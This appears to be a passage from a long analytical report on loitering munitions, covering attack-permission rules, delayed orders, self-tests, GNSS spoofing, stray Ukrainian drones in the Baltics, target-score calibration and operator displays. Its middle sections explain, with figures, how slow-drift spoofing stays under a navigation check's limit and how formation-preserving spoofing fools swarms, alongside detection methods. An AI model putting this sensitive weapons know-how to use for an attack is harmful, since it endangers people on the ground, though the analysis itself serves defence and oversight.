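If the same threshold both removes and restores a permission, the weapon can repeatedly lose and regain it, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Suppose munition 4 may attack only while its software rates the quality of its camera picture at 80 or more out of 100. Smoke drifts across, and the scores, taken every 5 seconds, are 84, 78, 82, 79, 83 and 77. Permission to attack changes five times in 25 seconds. If each report takes 5 seconds to reach the commander, the screen shows the opposite of the true permission from the first drop onwards.

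The remedy is hysteresis, which engineers use to stop a thermostat from switching a heater on and off every few seconds. The weapon gets separate thresholds for losing and regaining the permission. If munition 4 loses it below 80 and regains it only after 30 seconds at 90 or above, the same scores cause one change instead of five. The price is that a munition whose camera really has recovered flies another 900 metres before it may attack, and the target may be gone by then. (These numbers are illustrative. Oktenli wants requirements to specify the process and leave the values to each weapon and mission.)

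Waiting for several good readings in a row is not enough by itself. Suppose each reading has a 40 per cent chance of looking good while the interference continues. The chance that six given readings in a row all look good is only 0.4 per cent, but ten minutes of readings taken every 5 seconds have about a one in four chance of containing such a run. An opponent who can pause the interference can also produce one deliberately. This is a good reason to also ask for a second source or an operator's approval.

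A restored permission should also depend on the evidence that justified it. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a vehicle in the camera picture, smoke hides it, and 20 seconds later the software picks up a vehicle, possibly a tractor, near the same spot. Under Oktenli's proposal, the earlier approval lapses if the target track, sensor frame, navigation solution, software model or policy changes before the attack, so the weapon would need new permission for the new track.

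If poor evidence takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can jam continuously to create a safe area for its own vehicles. Oktenli replies to this objection that leaving the permission in place does not defeat the jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to decide before the mission what a degraded weapon may still do. It should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so it might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return. It might even attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agree. He adds that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. If one good reading restores full permission, an enemy can use such interference to influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

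This answers only part of the objection. Wherever permission to attack depends on the link, continuous jamming still protects the enemy's tanks, and Ukrainian units that expect to lose the link within minutes would have little use for such a weapon. They could base the permission on onboard sensors instead, which Oktenli's scheme allows, but the commander would then have less control while the link is down. He accepts that a short-range defence under mass attack needs different recovery rules from a munition circling near civilians. His article proposes the scheme without trials, so it doesn't show how many legitimate attacks a slow recovery would prevent.

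### Late orders and conflicting records

A returning link can also deliver orders that the commander no longer wants. Halpern and Moses define a truly asynchronous system as one in which any message may take an unlimited time to arrive, and a relay that stores messages comes close to this. Suppose the operator sends order 8, which extends munition 4's permission to attack until 14:55, and a relay holds it. A minute later the commander changes the plan, and order 9, which withdraws the permission, reaches the munition directly. If the relay then delivers order 8 and the munition accepts it, the munition regains permission to attack.

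The munition can avoid obeying a late, outdated order by rejecting any order numbered lower than the last one it accepted, but each order must then contain all the current instructions. Suppose order 8 moves the boundary of the search area and order 9 covers only permission to attack. If order 9 arrives first, the munition will reject order 8 and keep the old boundary. Numbering also fails if two control stations both issue an order 9, so only one station at a time should assign the numbers. Every order should also expire at a set time, in case a late order is the only one that arrives.

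When the link returns, the control station and the munition may hold different accounts of the silence. Suppose the recall at 14:22 was order 7, and it never arrived. At 14:32 the two records could look like this:

| | Control station's record | Munition 4's record |
|---|---|---|
| Last order | Order 7 (return), sent at 14:22 | Order 6 (search), accepted at 14:02 |
| Events since 14:20 | Predicted: flew home and landed at 14:27 | Searched, began a dive at 14:27, called it off |
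| Position at 14:32 | Predicted: at the launcher | 8.6 km east of the launcher, error up to 440 m |

Software that kept the newer entry in each row would show order 7 as the munition's current order, even though the munition never received it. The munition's log is normally the better record of what it did, but the commander's intentions are better recorded in the control station's list. The station should therefore replace its predictions with the munition's log, mark order 7 as not received, and save a copy of the original predictions so that investigators can see what the commander was relying on. The positions in the log may still be wrong if an enemy was spoofing the munition's navigation.

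The operator can safely resend the recall at once, because an unnecessary recall only wastes a search. An undelivered attack order should go back to the commander for a new decision, because the target may have moved while the link was down. Reports that the munition stored while out of contact belong in the record under their original times, but the commander should hear immediately about the dive at 14:27, because the vehicle may have belonged to the platoon.

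## Can the weapon be trusted to report its own condition correctly?

When the link returns, munition 4's log can show what happened during the silence only if its values are correct. Live reports have the same weakness. No check on the link will reveal a false position or a wrongly identified target, so either the onboard software or someone outside has to catch the error.

### How a weapon tests itself

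A built-in test is a check that a machine runs on its own parts. Before launch, a munition can move its control surfaces, measure whether they moved, and read each sensor. In flight, the software mostly looks for impossible values. A range check rejects a battery charge of 130 per cent. A rate check rejects a position 900 metres from the previous one, because munition 4 covers only about 150 metres between reports. The software can also compare sensors. If two altimeters disagree, it can detect that one is wrong, and a third altimeter usually lets it identify which.

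These checks miss values that are wrong but plausible. A battery sensor stuck at 24 per cent passes both the range check and the rate check, which flags only changes that are too fast. Three barometric altimeters will still agree if the crew entered the wrong air pressure before launch. Near sea level, an error of 10 hectopascals puts all three about 80 metres out.

Some parts are hard to test. Software can confirm that current flows through the fuze circuit, but the only complete test of a fuze destroys the munition. A loose connector may work on the ground and fail in the vibration of a dive. A "healthy" report therefore means that the munition passed the tests its designers thought to include, and those tests check little about some parts.

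### How a false position passes the checks

Navigation software continuously predicts the munition's position from its motion sensors and measures how far the satellite fix is from that prediction. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix, unless the difference is too large, in which case it rejects the fix. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes this check in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. PX4 converts the difference into a test ratio and rejects any reading whose ratio exceeds 1. It treats a long run of rejected readings as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor.

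This works well against a crude attack. If counterfeit signals suddenly put munition 4 two kilometres from its true position, the software will reject them at once. But a patient attacker can get past the check by moving the false position slowly. Suppose the software accepts any fix within 10 metres of its prediction and, once a second, moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the fix. If the enemy shifts the counterfeit position north by 1 metre every second, the difference between the fix and the prediction settles at 5 metres, which is within the limit, so the software keeps accepting the fixes. It settles there because the estimate must move 1 metre a second to keep up, and 1 metre is a fifth of 5. In general, the difference settles at r/K, where r is the shift per reading and K is the share of the difference that the software corrects.

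Five metres is half the limit, so the software keeps accepting the fixes. After ten minutes the calculated position is almost 600 metres north of the true one. The autopilot has steered to keep the calculated position on the planned route, so the munition is almost 600 metres south of that route. The commander's map shows munition 4 on the route, with a stated error of 10 metres.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) gives a more general condition under which false fixes pass this kind of check. The difference is at most the software's worst estimation error plus the worst disturbance to the satellite reading, so an attacker can keep it under the limit by keeping the disturbance small enough.

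A better monitor averages many readings. In normal flight the differences scatter around zero, while under a slow attack they tend to fall on one side. Suppose the random scatter has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the monitor raises an alarm when the average is five standard errors from zero. It then needs only four readings to detect a steady difference of 5 metres. If the enemy slows the shift to 0.1 metres a second, the difference shrinks to half a metre and detection takes 400 readings, or nearly seven minutes, but by then the position is only about 40 metres wrong. The attacker therefore can't create a large error without being detected. Real monitors do less well, because genuine satellite errors also drift slowly in one direction, and a monitor sensitive enough to catch every attack will often mistake that drift for an attack.

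*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to set the alarm. The researchers found that a monitor that smooths the differences and looks for their peak could catch a slow, covert drift. They set its threshold to give false alarms in 5 per cent of runs without an attack. When they tested each of ten attack-free runs against a threshold set without that run's data, one gave a false alarm. That is 10 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

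Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, monitored a drone's decisions instead of its satellite signals. The drone's software includes a neural network, the critic, that repeatedly estimates how well the flight is likely to go. After each estimate, the monitor calculates the probability that the pattern of estimates has just changed, so it doesn't need to collect a large batch of readings first. It detected slow-drift attacks with fewer false alarms and fewer misses than conventional spoofing detectors. A monitor like this depends on the critic having learned what a normal flight looks like, so an unusual but harmless mission could set it off.

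### Drones that crossed borders

Since March 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia have repeatedly come down in Finland and the Baltic states. The Finnish cases have the clearest official explanation. Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, reports that police and border guards investigated four drones found in March and April and concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course. All four carried explosives. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), they were fixed-wing Vendetta drones about two metres across, and one exploded when it hit trees.

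Jamming should be less deceptive than spoofing, because the software can detect the loss of its satellite fix and increase its stated error. But wind can make even the increased figure too small. A munition that calculates its position from airspeed and heading cannot detect wind. An uncorrected crosswind of 10 metres per second will carry it 6 kilometres sideways in ten minutes, whereas the rule of thumb from the earlier example, 2 per cent of the distance flown, would give an error of about 370 metres.

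It is unclear whether the Finnish drones made this particular mistake. Demokraatti quotes the head of the border guard's investigation as saying that his service could trace the routes over the Gulf of Finland but not back to the launch sites, and that Ukraine does not share such details. The case is strong evidence that interference can send armed drones into the wrong country, but weaker evidence about the positions their software calculated on the way.

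Elsewhere, officials suspect spoofing. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania had counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters by late May, up from three at the start of 2025, and that they reach up to 450 kilometres. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* describes a slow form of spoofing, in which false signals bend a drone's path so gradually that its autopilot doesn't correct it. Ukraine's foreign minister says Russia diverts the drones on purpose. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, thinks claims of systematic redirection are likely exaggerated and that ordinary disruption explains most cases.

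In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, lists human or technical errors in setting the routes as possible causes, alongside Russian interference. A route error is the hardest of these to detect from a status report. If somebody typed in the wrong coordinates, the munition measures its position accurately, follows its plan exactly and passes every test. Comparing the onboard plan with the control station's copy doesn't reveal the mistake, because both contain it.

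Herem also pointed out that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia over the same months, so the 39 were a small share. That share is a poor measure of how often navigation failed, because the count leaves out drones that strayed over Russia or fell into the sea. Known cases can also remain unexplained. One drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant in March, and Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed the case because too little of the wreck survived to establish where it came from. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, count at least four more drones that strayed into Baltic airspace overnight in November. Herem said nobody had yet confirmed why one of them reached Estonia.

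The most serious incident may have involved a second kind of error. On 7 May, two drones hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border, and damaged four empty tanks (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' centre for unmanned systems, notes that both drones hit the same point. He suggests that they were searching for the kind of target they were programmed to hit, and that the tanks resembled ones in Russia (European Pravda, *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit oil depot*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, interference brought the drones to the wrong country, and their target recognition then worked more or less as designed.

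### When the target score is wrong

Target-recognition software usually gives each object a score, such as "tank, 94 per cent". The score is calibrated if 94 per cent of the objects given that score really are tanks. To measure calibration, engineers sort test images into groups with similar scores, compare each group's average score with the share the software got right, and average the gaps. Suppose a group of 1,000 vehicles has an average score of 90 per cent. If the software identified 900 of them correctly, the gap is zero. If the army then moves to a new region, where the software gives the same scores but identifies only 600 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, the gap is 30 percentage points. Nobody can calculate that gap during the battle, because they would need to know what the objects really were.

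The usual way of calculating the score explains much of the problem. The software first gives each type of object a raw number for how well the image fits it. It then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get the scores. Suppose a clear picture of a tank gets 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car", which makes the score for "tank" 94 per cent. A picture of a tractor fits none of the types well and gets 3, 0 and –1. Each number is 2 lower, but the scores depend only on the differences between the numbers, so the tractor also scores 94 per cent as a tank.

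One way to detect unfamiliar objects is to check the raw numbers before the software converts them. The logarithm of the sum in the formula is 5.1 for the tank and 3.1 for the tractor, so a limit of 4 would separate them. But designers can set the limit using only the images they have, and a tank under camouflage netting may fall below it. A higher limit makes the munition pass up more targets, while a lower one lets through more tractors that look a lot like tanks.

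A score can also mislead because the mix of objects has changed, even when every object is familiar and the picture is perfect. Suppose the software labels 95 per cent of tanks and 1 per cent of tractors as tanks. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of the objects it calls tanks are tanks. In farmland with 100 tractors for every tank, the figure drops to 49 per cent.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures will be common and hard to notice. It gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which engineers train a model on many landscapes but keep adjusting it until it does well in European tests, which makes it worse in the tropics. The paper makes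 a case for regulation and does not measure how often this happens in fielded weapons.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes one public demonstration from 2020, in which a military sensor company's executive said that the firm's software could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The article also reports on a study by Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which explains that soldiers can watch for an error that testing has revealed. But they have no reason to doubt the report if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and no test included radiators.

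Neither good calibration nor a check for unfamiliar objects would have stopped the strike that Kairišs describes. The tanks at Rēzekne were fuel tanks, and probably looked ordinary to the software. The error was in the drone's position estimate, which a geographic limit also relies on. Such a drone could have reported "inside assigned area, target matched, confidence high", and only the first part would have been false.

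### How far to believe "healthy"

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of navigation faults and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of healthy munitions. The share of its "healthy" reports that are wrong depends heavily on the share of munitions that are faulty.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 munitions are faulty on a quiet day. The monitor catches 18 of them and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound munitions and passes the other 931, so 2 of its 933 "healthy" reports are wrong. If interference makes 400 of the 1,000 munitions faulty, the monitor still misses only a tenth of the faulty ones, but that is now 40 munitions. Because fewer munitions are sound, a larger share of the "healthy" reports are wrong. If the interference also cuts the monitor's detection rate to 30 per cent, it misses 280.

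| Situation | Faulty, out of 1,000 | Faulty but reported healthy | All "healthy" reports | Share of them wrong | Alarms per 12 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 20 | 2 | 933 | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| Interference | 400 | 40 | 610 | 6.6% | 4.7 |
| Interference that also fools the monitor | 400 | 280 | 850 | 33% | 1.8 |

The same word on the screen is wrong in about one in 470 reports in the first row and one in three in the last. The manufacturer's test results would normally give only the 90 and 5 per cent figures. The share of faulty munitions has to be estimated from other evidence, such as nearby units losing their satellite signals.

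The last column shows why a commander should not judge the interference by counting alarms. With twelve munitions in the air, ordinary interference produces about five alarms, which is hard to miss. Interference that also fools the monitor produces fewer than two, which looks much more like a day without interference that happened to have more alarms than usual.

An alarm does not prove a fault either. On the quiet day, 49 of the 67 alarms are false, so a commander who recalled every flagged munition would mostly recall sound ones. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate also has to apply to a stated period. If it applied separately to each of munition 4's 600 reports, a sound munition would raise about 30 false alarms per flight. If only one flight in 20 is to have a false alarm, each check can raise one only about once in 12,000 times.

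### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a sensor that does not use satellites. According to C4ISRNET, Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry antennas that filter out spoofed signals, along with cameras and motion sensors that hold the course when satellite navigation fails. This equipment adds cost and weight to a drone that flies only once. A camera that compares the ground with a stored map is of little use in fog or over open water. Motion sensors work anywhere, but their errors build up over time.

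Software can also make sensors that look independent depend on each other. In the slow attack on munition 4, the software kept correcting its position estimate with false satellite fixes, so comparing that estimate with the satellite fixes afterwards could not reveal the error. A useful check requires the munition to keep a second estimate that has had no satellite corrections since before the interference began, though this estimate will be several hundred metres off by the end.

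A second drone can check the first from outside. In the worst row of the table, 33 per cent of "healthy" reports are wrong. If a second drone observes each munition that reported "healthy", finds 90 per cent of the remaining faults and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound munitions, that share drops to 4.9 per cent. But if the second drone gets its own position from the same counterfeit signals, it passes all 280 faulty munitions and still rejects some sound ones, so the share rises to 34 per cent. The commander would then trust the reports more, although they had become no more reliable. Even when the check works, it takes up a second drone and adds radio signals that an enemy can locate.

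Drones that fly together can check their reported positions by measuring the distances between them, but *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* shows that this check can miss false signals. If the signals move every drone's reported position by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between those positions stay correct. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) describes a way to detect this from signal timing. A counterfeit transmitter is much closer than any satellite, so its signal reaches drones in different places with slightly different timing. In simulation, the strength of the evidence grew with the fourth power of the swarm's width, so a swarm 300 metres across produced about 123 times as much as one 90 metres across. The evidence was weaker when the satellites were bunched high overhead. Spreading the swarm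 out makes spoofing much easier to detect, but it also puts munitions over more ground and makes each one harder to keep away from friendly troops.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of that type, so that large numbers fail together. Suppose each of twelve munitions has a 2 per cent chance of a certain fault. If the faults are independent, there is a 21.5 per cent chance that at least one munition has it and practically no chance that all twelve do. If the fault comes from a shared software error, there is a 2 per cent chance that all twelve have it, and their false reports will agree. A different model of drone, or a soldier with binoculars, is therefore a better check on one munition's report than the other eleven munitions are.

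Ground radar doesn't use the shared software, but it may miss objects flying at low altitude. Herem told reporters that Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. More radars and acoustic sensors would help, though local commanders will rarely have them.

Designers can also put a monitor on a separate processor, with its own clock and power supply, and give it a few simple rules. One rule might raise an alarm if the munition has accepted a recall and has not turned within 15 seconds. Engineers can test a program this short far more thoroughly than the main software, and it will keep running if the main software crashes. The monitor adds weight and a new source of false alarms, and somebody has to decide in advance which computer takes priority when their outputs conflict. If the monitor reads the same satellite receiver as the main software, it will accept the same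 false position. It will also use the same wrong boundary if the crew entered one incorrectly.

The easiest improvement is for each munition to send some of its evidence along with its conclusion. Instead of "navigation: no fault", munition 4 could report "no fault, satellite fix consistently 5 metres north of prediction, last camera match 11 minutes ago". The control station can compare that with reports from the other munitions, and if all twelve show the same northward offset, an attack is more likely than twelve separate faults. The report on the target would include the raw fit as well as the percentage, and preferably a small picture.

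A picture is far too large for a poor link, but the age of the last independent position check would fit. Four bits would cover it in steps of a few minutes, with one code for "never". The short report from the earlier example would grow from 55 bits to 59, and so from seven bytes to eight. A commander could then tell a munition that has recently compared its position with the ground from one that has relied on satellites since take-off. The addition would not reveal a sensor that was feeding false evidence into the report, and it would give a busy commander one more thing to read.

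## How do people read and misread status displays?

Even a correct and recent report is useful only if somebody draws the right conclusion from it. That takes three steps, which psychologists call perception (noticing a change), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (predicting what will follow). Together, these steps make up situation awareness. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats situation awareness as central to controlling such weapons.

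Suppose munition 4 is 3 kilometres from the platoon and its mode changes from "transit" to "search". The commander has to see the word change, understand that the munition is now one mode away from attacking, and work out that it could reach the platoon in 100 seconds. A commander who does only the first two may warn the platoon too late.

### Noticing a change, or the lack of one

Twelve munitions that report every 5 seconds send 144 reports a minute, or 7,200 in a 50-minute flight. If each munition changes mode four times, only 48 of those reports contain a new mode. Every report makes a symbol jump on the map, so a jump rarely means that the munition's mode has changed. If a mode changes while the commander is on the radio, the new mode will look no different from an old one unless the display marks it until somebody responds.

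Drones are also harder to watch than ground vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated autonomous car or drone while up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Hazards could come from 8 positions around the car, but from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. A vest that vibrated to show the hazard's location improved their awareness ratings without adding to their workload, even with the screens switched off.

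That is good evidence that touch can draw attention to a hazard, but weaker evidence that people understood the situation better. They rated their own awareness, and the paper cites a comparison in which such ratings were more closely related to people's confidence than to their knowledge.

It is harder still to notice that a display has stopped updating. Munition 4 normally spends twenty minutes in "search", so a display that froze ten minutes ago looks normal. The map may not reveal the freeze either, because a munition circling with a radius of 300 metres hardly moves on a map where its symbol covers 500 metres. People easily assume that an unchanged display means the situation has not changed. A counter that shows the age of the last report would help, because it keeps rising when reports stop.

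An alarm is the other obvious remedy, but people soon learn to ignore it if it is usually false. In the earlier example of twelve munitions on a link that loses 60 per cent of reports, a 50-second time-out produced about 17 false alarms per flight. If one munition really crashes, 17 of the 18 alarms are false, and checking each one for 20 seconds would take six minutes. An operator who stops checking will miss the crash. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can affect even a conscientious operator, because ignoring the alarm has nearly always been the right decision.

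Alarms with more than two levels may help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites experiments in which people did better with "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" than with only "ok" and "too high". It also cites experiments in which finer grades of certainty brought no benefit. The two time limits suggested earlier, amber for an old report and "lost" for a long silence, follow the three-level pattern that worked better.

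### Misunderstanding the mode

Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in. Some loitering munitions have one mode in which they can attack on their own and another in which they need a person's approval, and the display might show "search" in both. An operator who wrongly believes that the munition needs approval will wait for a request that never comes, and one who wrongly believes that it can attack on its own will wait for an attack that it cannot start without approval.

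Puscas describes preliminary research on cars that found a similar problem. Crashes happened when drivers thought the car was more automated than it was at that moment, and the danger was greatest between partial and high automation. A driver at least has a steering wheel and a view of the road, while a weapon's operator may have only a word on a screen. The mode can also change without the operator doing anything, for example when the link fails and the lost-link behaviour begins.

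Experience with older equipment can make the confusion worse, because operators tend to read a new interface as though it were the one they already know. Puscas warns that training can become mere "habit transfer". She reports recommendations that displays show the automation's mode and limits and support people through changes of mode. For munition 4, this could mean replacing "search" with "search, may attack without approval". The longer label takes up more of the screen but removes the most dangerous ambiguity.

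### Trusting the display too much or too little

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People are most likely to over-trust a system that usually works. Puscas calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure and be able to take over. People cannot pay close attention to a screen for hours when nothing happens on it. Selecting and training operators helps, but error rates still rise the longer they supervise.

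A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose munitions of the same type as munition 4 have completed 20 flights without a false report. Even if one flight in seven normally produced a false report, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 20. An operator who has watched all 20 flights will probably trust the reports much more than that record justifies.

Poor training can make human supervision ineffective. Puscas quotes a US Army psychologist's conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have a correct display and a working abort button, but if they cannot tell when the software is wrong, they have no reason to press the button.

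Operators can also trust a system too little, so telling them to be more suspicious is not a general solution. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser was right 87 per cent of the time, but the students followed it only 71 per cent of the time. The ships passed each other more than twice as far apart when the students followed the advice as when they did not.

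### Does showing the system's reasoning help?

To help people judge automated advice, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model in which a display can show three levels of information: the system's goal, the reasons for its recommendation, and the predicted outcome. The third level can include uncertainties.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested how software's explanations of its plans affected people directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong. As the display explained more, people performed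 better and trusted the software more, while their workload and response times did not increase.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes two experiments in which trust rose as displays gave more explanation, but did not rise further when they also showed uncertainty. This is reassuring, because showing a system's uncertainty should not make people trust it more.

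Later experiments show where the gain in accuracy comes from. Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, in which they chose between two uncrewed vehicles on the basis of travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The software recommended the right vehicle 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions the display showed how the software had weighted these factors, and in the other half it also showed the calculations and the expected results. These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels:

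| Measure | Less explanation | More explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

With the fuller explanation, the students made nearly five more correct choices in 100 missions, almost all of them by accepting good advice. With either display, they still accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations. For a weapon, accepting bad advice is the more serious error, because it may lead to an attack on a tractor, whereas rejecting good advice may let a tank escape.

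The other 67 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The students used the labels, but the labels did not improve their overall accuracy. They rejected 74 per cent of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat" confident, but only 64 per cent of those labelled "highly" confident.

This was a sensible way for the students to divide their attention. Only 5 of every 50 "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, and the students let about 2 of those errors through. At the lower confidence, they let through about 5 errors in every 50 recommendations. But the strategy depends on correct labels. If the software moved to unfamiliar terrain and its "highly confident" recommendations were right only 60 per cent of the time, students with the same habits would let through about 7 errors in every 50.

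In the 2025 ship experiments, Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing the adviser's confidence next to its advice. Explaining in advance how the adviser worked did seem to help. In another experiment, 72 students learned before they started that the adviser considered safety, efficiency and the collision rules. They followed its advice more often and steered more safely than students in the earlier study. However, the earlier adviser did not consider the collision rules, so that change may explain some of the improvement. If the result holds for weapons, it would be useful because a briefing before launch uses no bandwidth on the data link.

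Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effects of explanations and recommendations. They gave 142 students a similar vehicle-selection task, with and without recommendations. Extra information improved the students' choices only when a recommendation came with it. The students also judged whether the information was accurate, and were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so it only slightly supports the worry that people stop checking once they have a recommendation.

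Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without the extra information and 17.8 seconds with it. But students who saw how the software had calculated each score were faster than those who saw only the final scores, taking 15.7 seconds rather than 19.9. Presumably the second group had to work out some of the calculation themselves.

The evidence on whether transparency improves accuracy is mixed. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found it greatly improved accuracy, while *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit and others found less accurate decisions because people became too ready to agree with the advice. In both vehicle-selection experiments, students learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. A commander may never find out whether a munition was where the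 display showed it, and so has far less chance to learn when to distrust the display.

### Directing robots with late reports

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested what happens when people get information late, rather than current information as in the experiments on advice. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. In the delayed conditions, orders and reports each took 10 seconds to arrive, so people waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. A third display kept the delay but drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot, showing where the robot would be if it held its speed and heading.

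| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions, m² per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |

The prediction recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. Walker and colleagues conclude that it removed the effect of the delay, because results with prediction did not differ significantly from results with no delay. With only 21 participants, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Walker and colleagues also do not report a direct statistical comparison between the two delayed displays. The experiment is encouraging evidence that showing predicted positions helps, but it does not establish that doing so fully offsets the delay.

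These robots moved at half a metre per second, so a 20-second prediction placed them only 10 metres ahead. Munition 4 flies 600 metres in that time, and it may not fly straight. Suppose it is circling with a radius of 300 metres. After 10 seconds, a straight-line prediction is wrong by 146 metres, while leaving the symbol at the last reported position is wrong by 288. After 20 seconds, the prediction is slightly worse than the old position, with an error of 536 metres compared with 505. Software that used the planned circle would predict the position much better, at least until the munition found a target.

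The experiment also looked at when people should leave a swarm alone. Each robot misread an ordered direction by a random amount, then gradually corrected itself by averaging its heading with its neighbours'. A new order introduced new errors and restarted the correction. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it another order. With the delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected, but it found fewer targets.

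In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that the effect exists for one class of mathematical systems and calculated the best time to intervene. They argued that people have limited ability to estimate that time themselves. In a later experiment, however, reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how much the robots agreed could improve performance.

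Waiting isn't always right. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, found that robots searching among obstacles and narrow passages needed some human direction, but that beyond a certain point more direction worsened their performance. For a commander, the risk of acting without waiting depends on the order. Repeating a recall does little harm, but redirecting a group that is still responding to the last order may break it up. A label such as "order accepted, group still turning" would help the commander tell a slow response from a failed one.

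### One symbol or twelve?

A display can show each munition or summarise the group. Nunnally, Walker and colleagues compared the two in *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, with 25 people and 30 simulated robots. Participants had ten minutes to find six coloured targets and match each to a region. On the poorest link, only one robot could report at a time. On the medium link, the display showed the group's average position, its spread as an ellipse, and how much the robots' headings differed. Robots that had broken away could also report individually. On the best link, every robot reported its position twice a second.

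People gave fewer orders on the poorest link, and their swarms held together less well, probably because people had to wait for enough reports to see what was happening. Results on the medium and best links did not differ significantly. Nunnally and colleagues conclude that the summary was good enough for this task, but they report only orders and how well the swarm stayed connected, not how many targets people matched correctly.

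The result may not carry over to armed munitions. In the experiment, a few stray robots mattered little as long as the swarm found its targets. For a platoon on the ground, a single stray munition may be the only one that matters, and it is easy to miss in an average. If one munition in a group of twelve wanders 2.4 kilometres to the west, the group's average position moves by only 200 metres.

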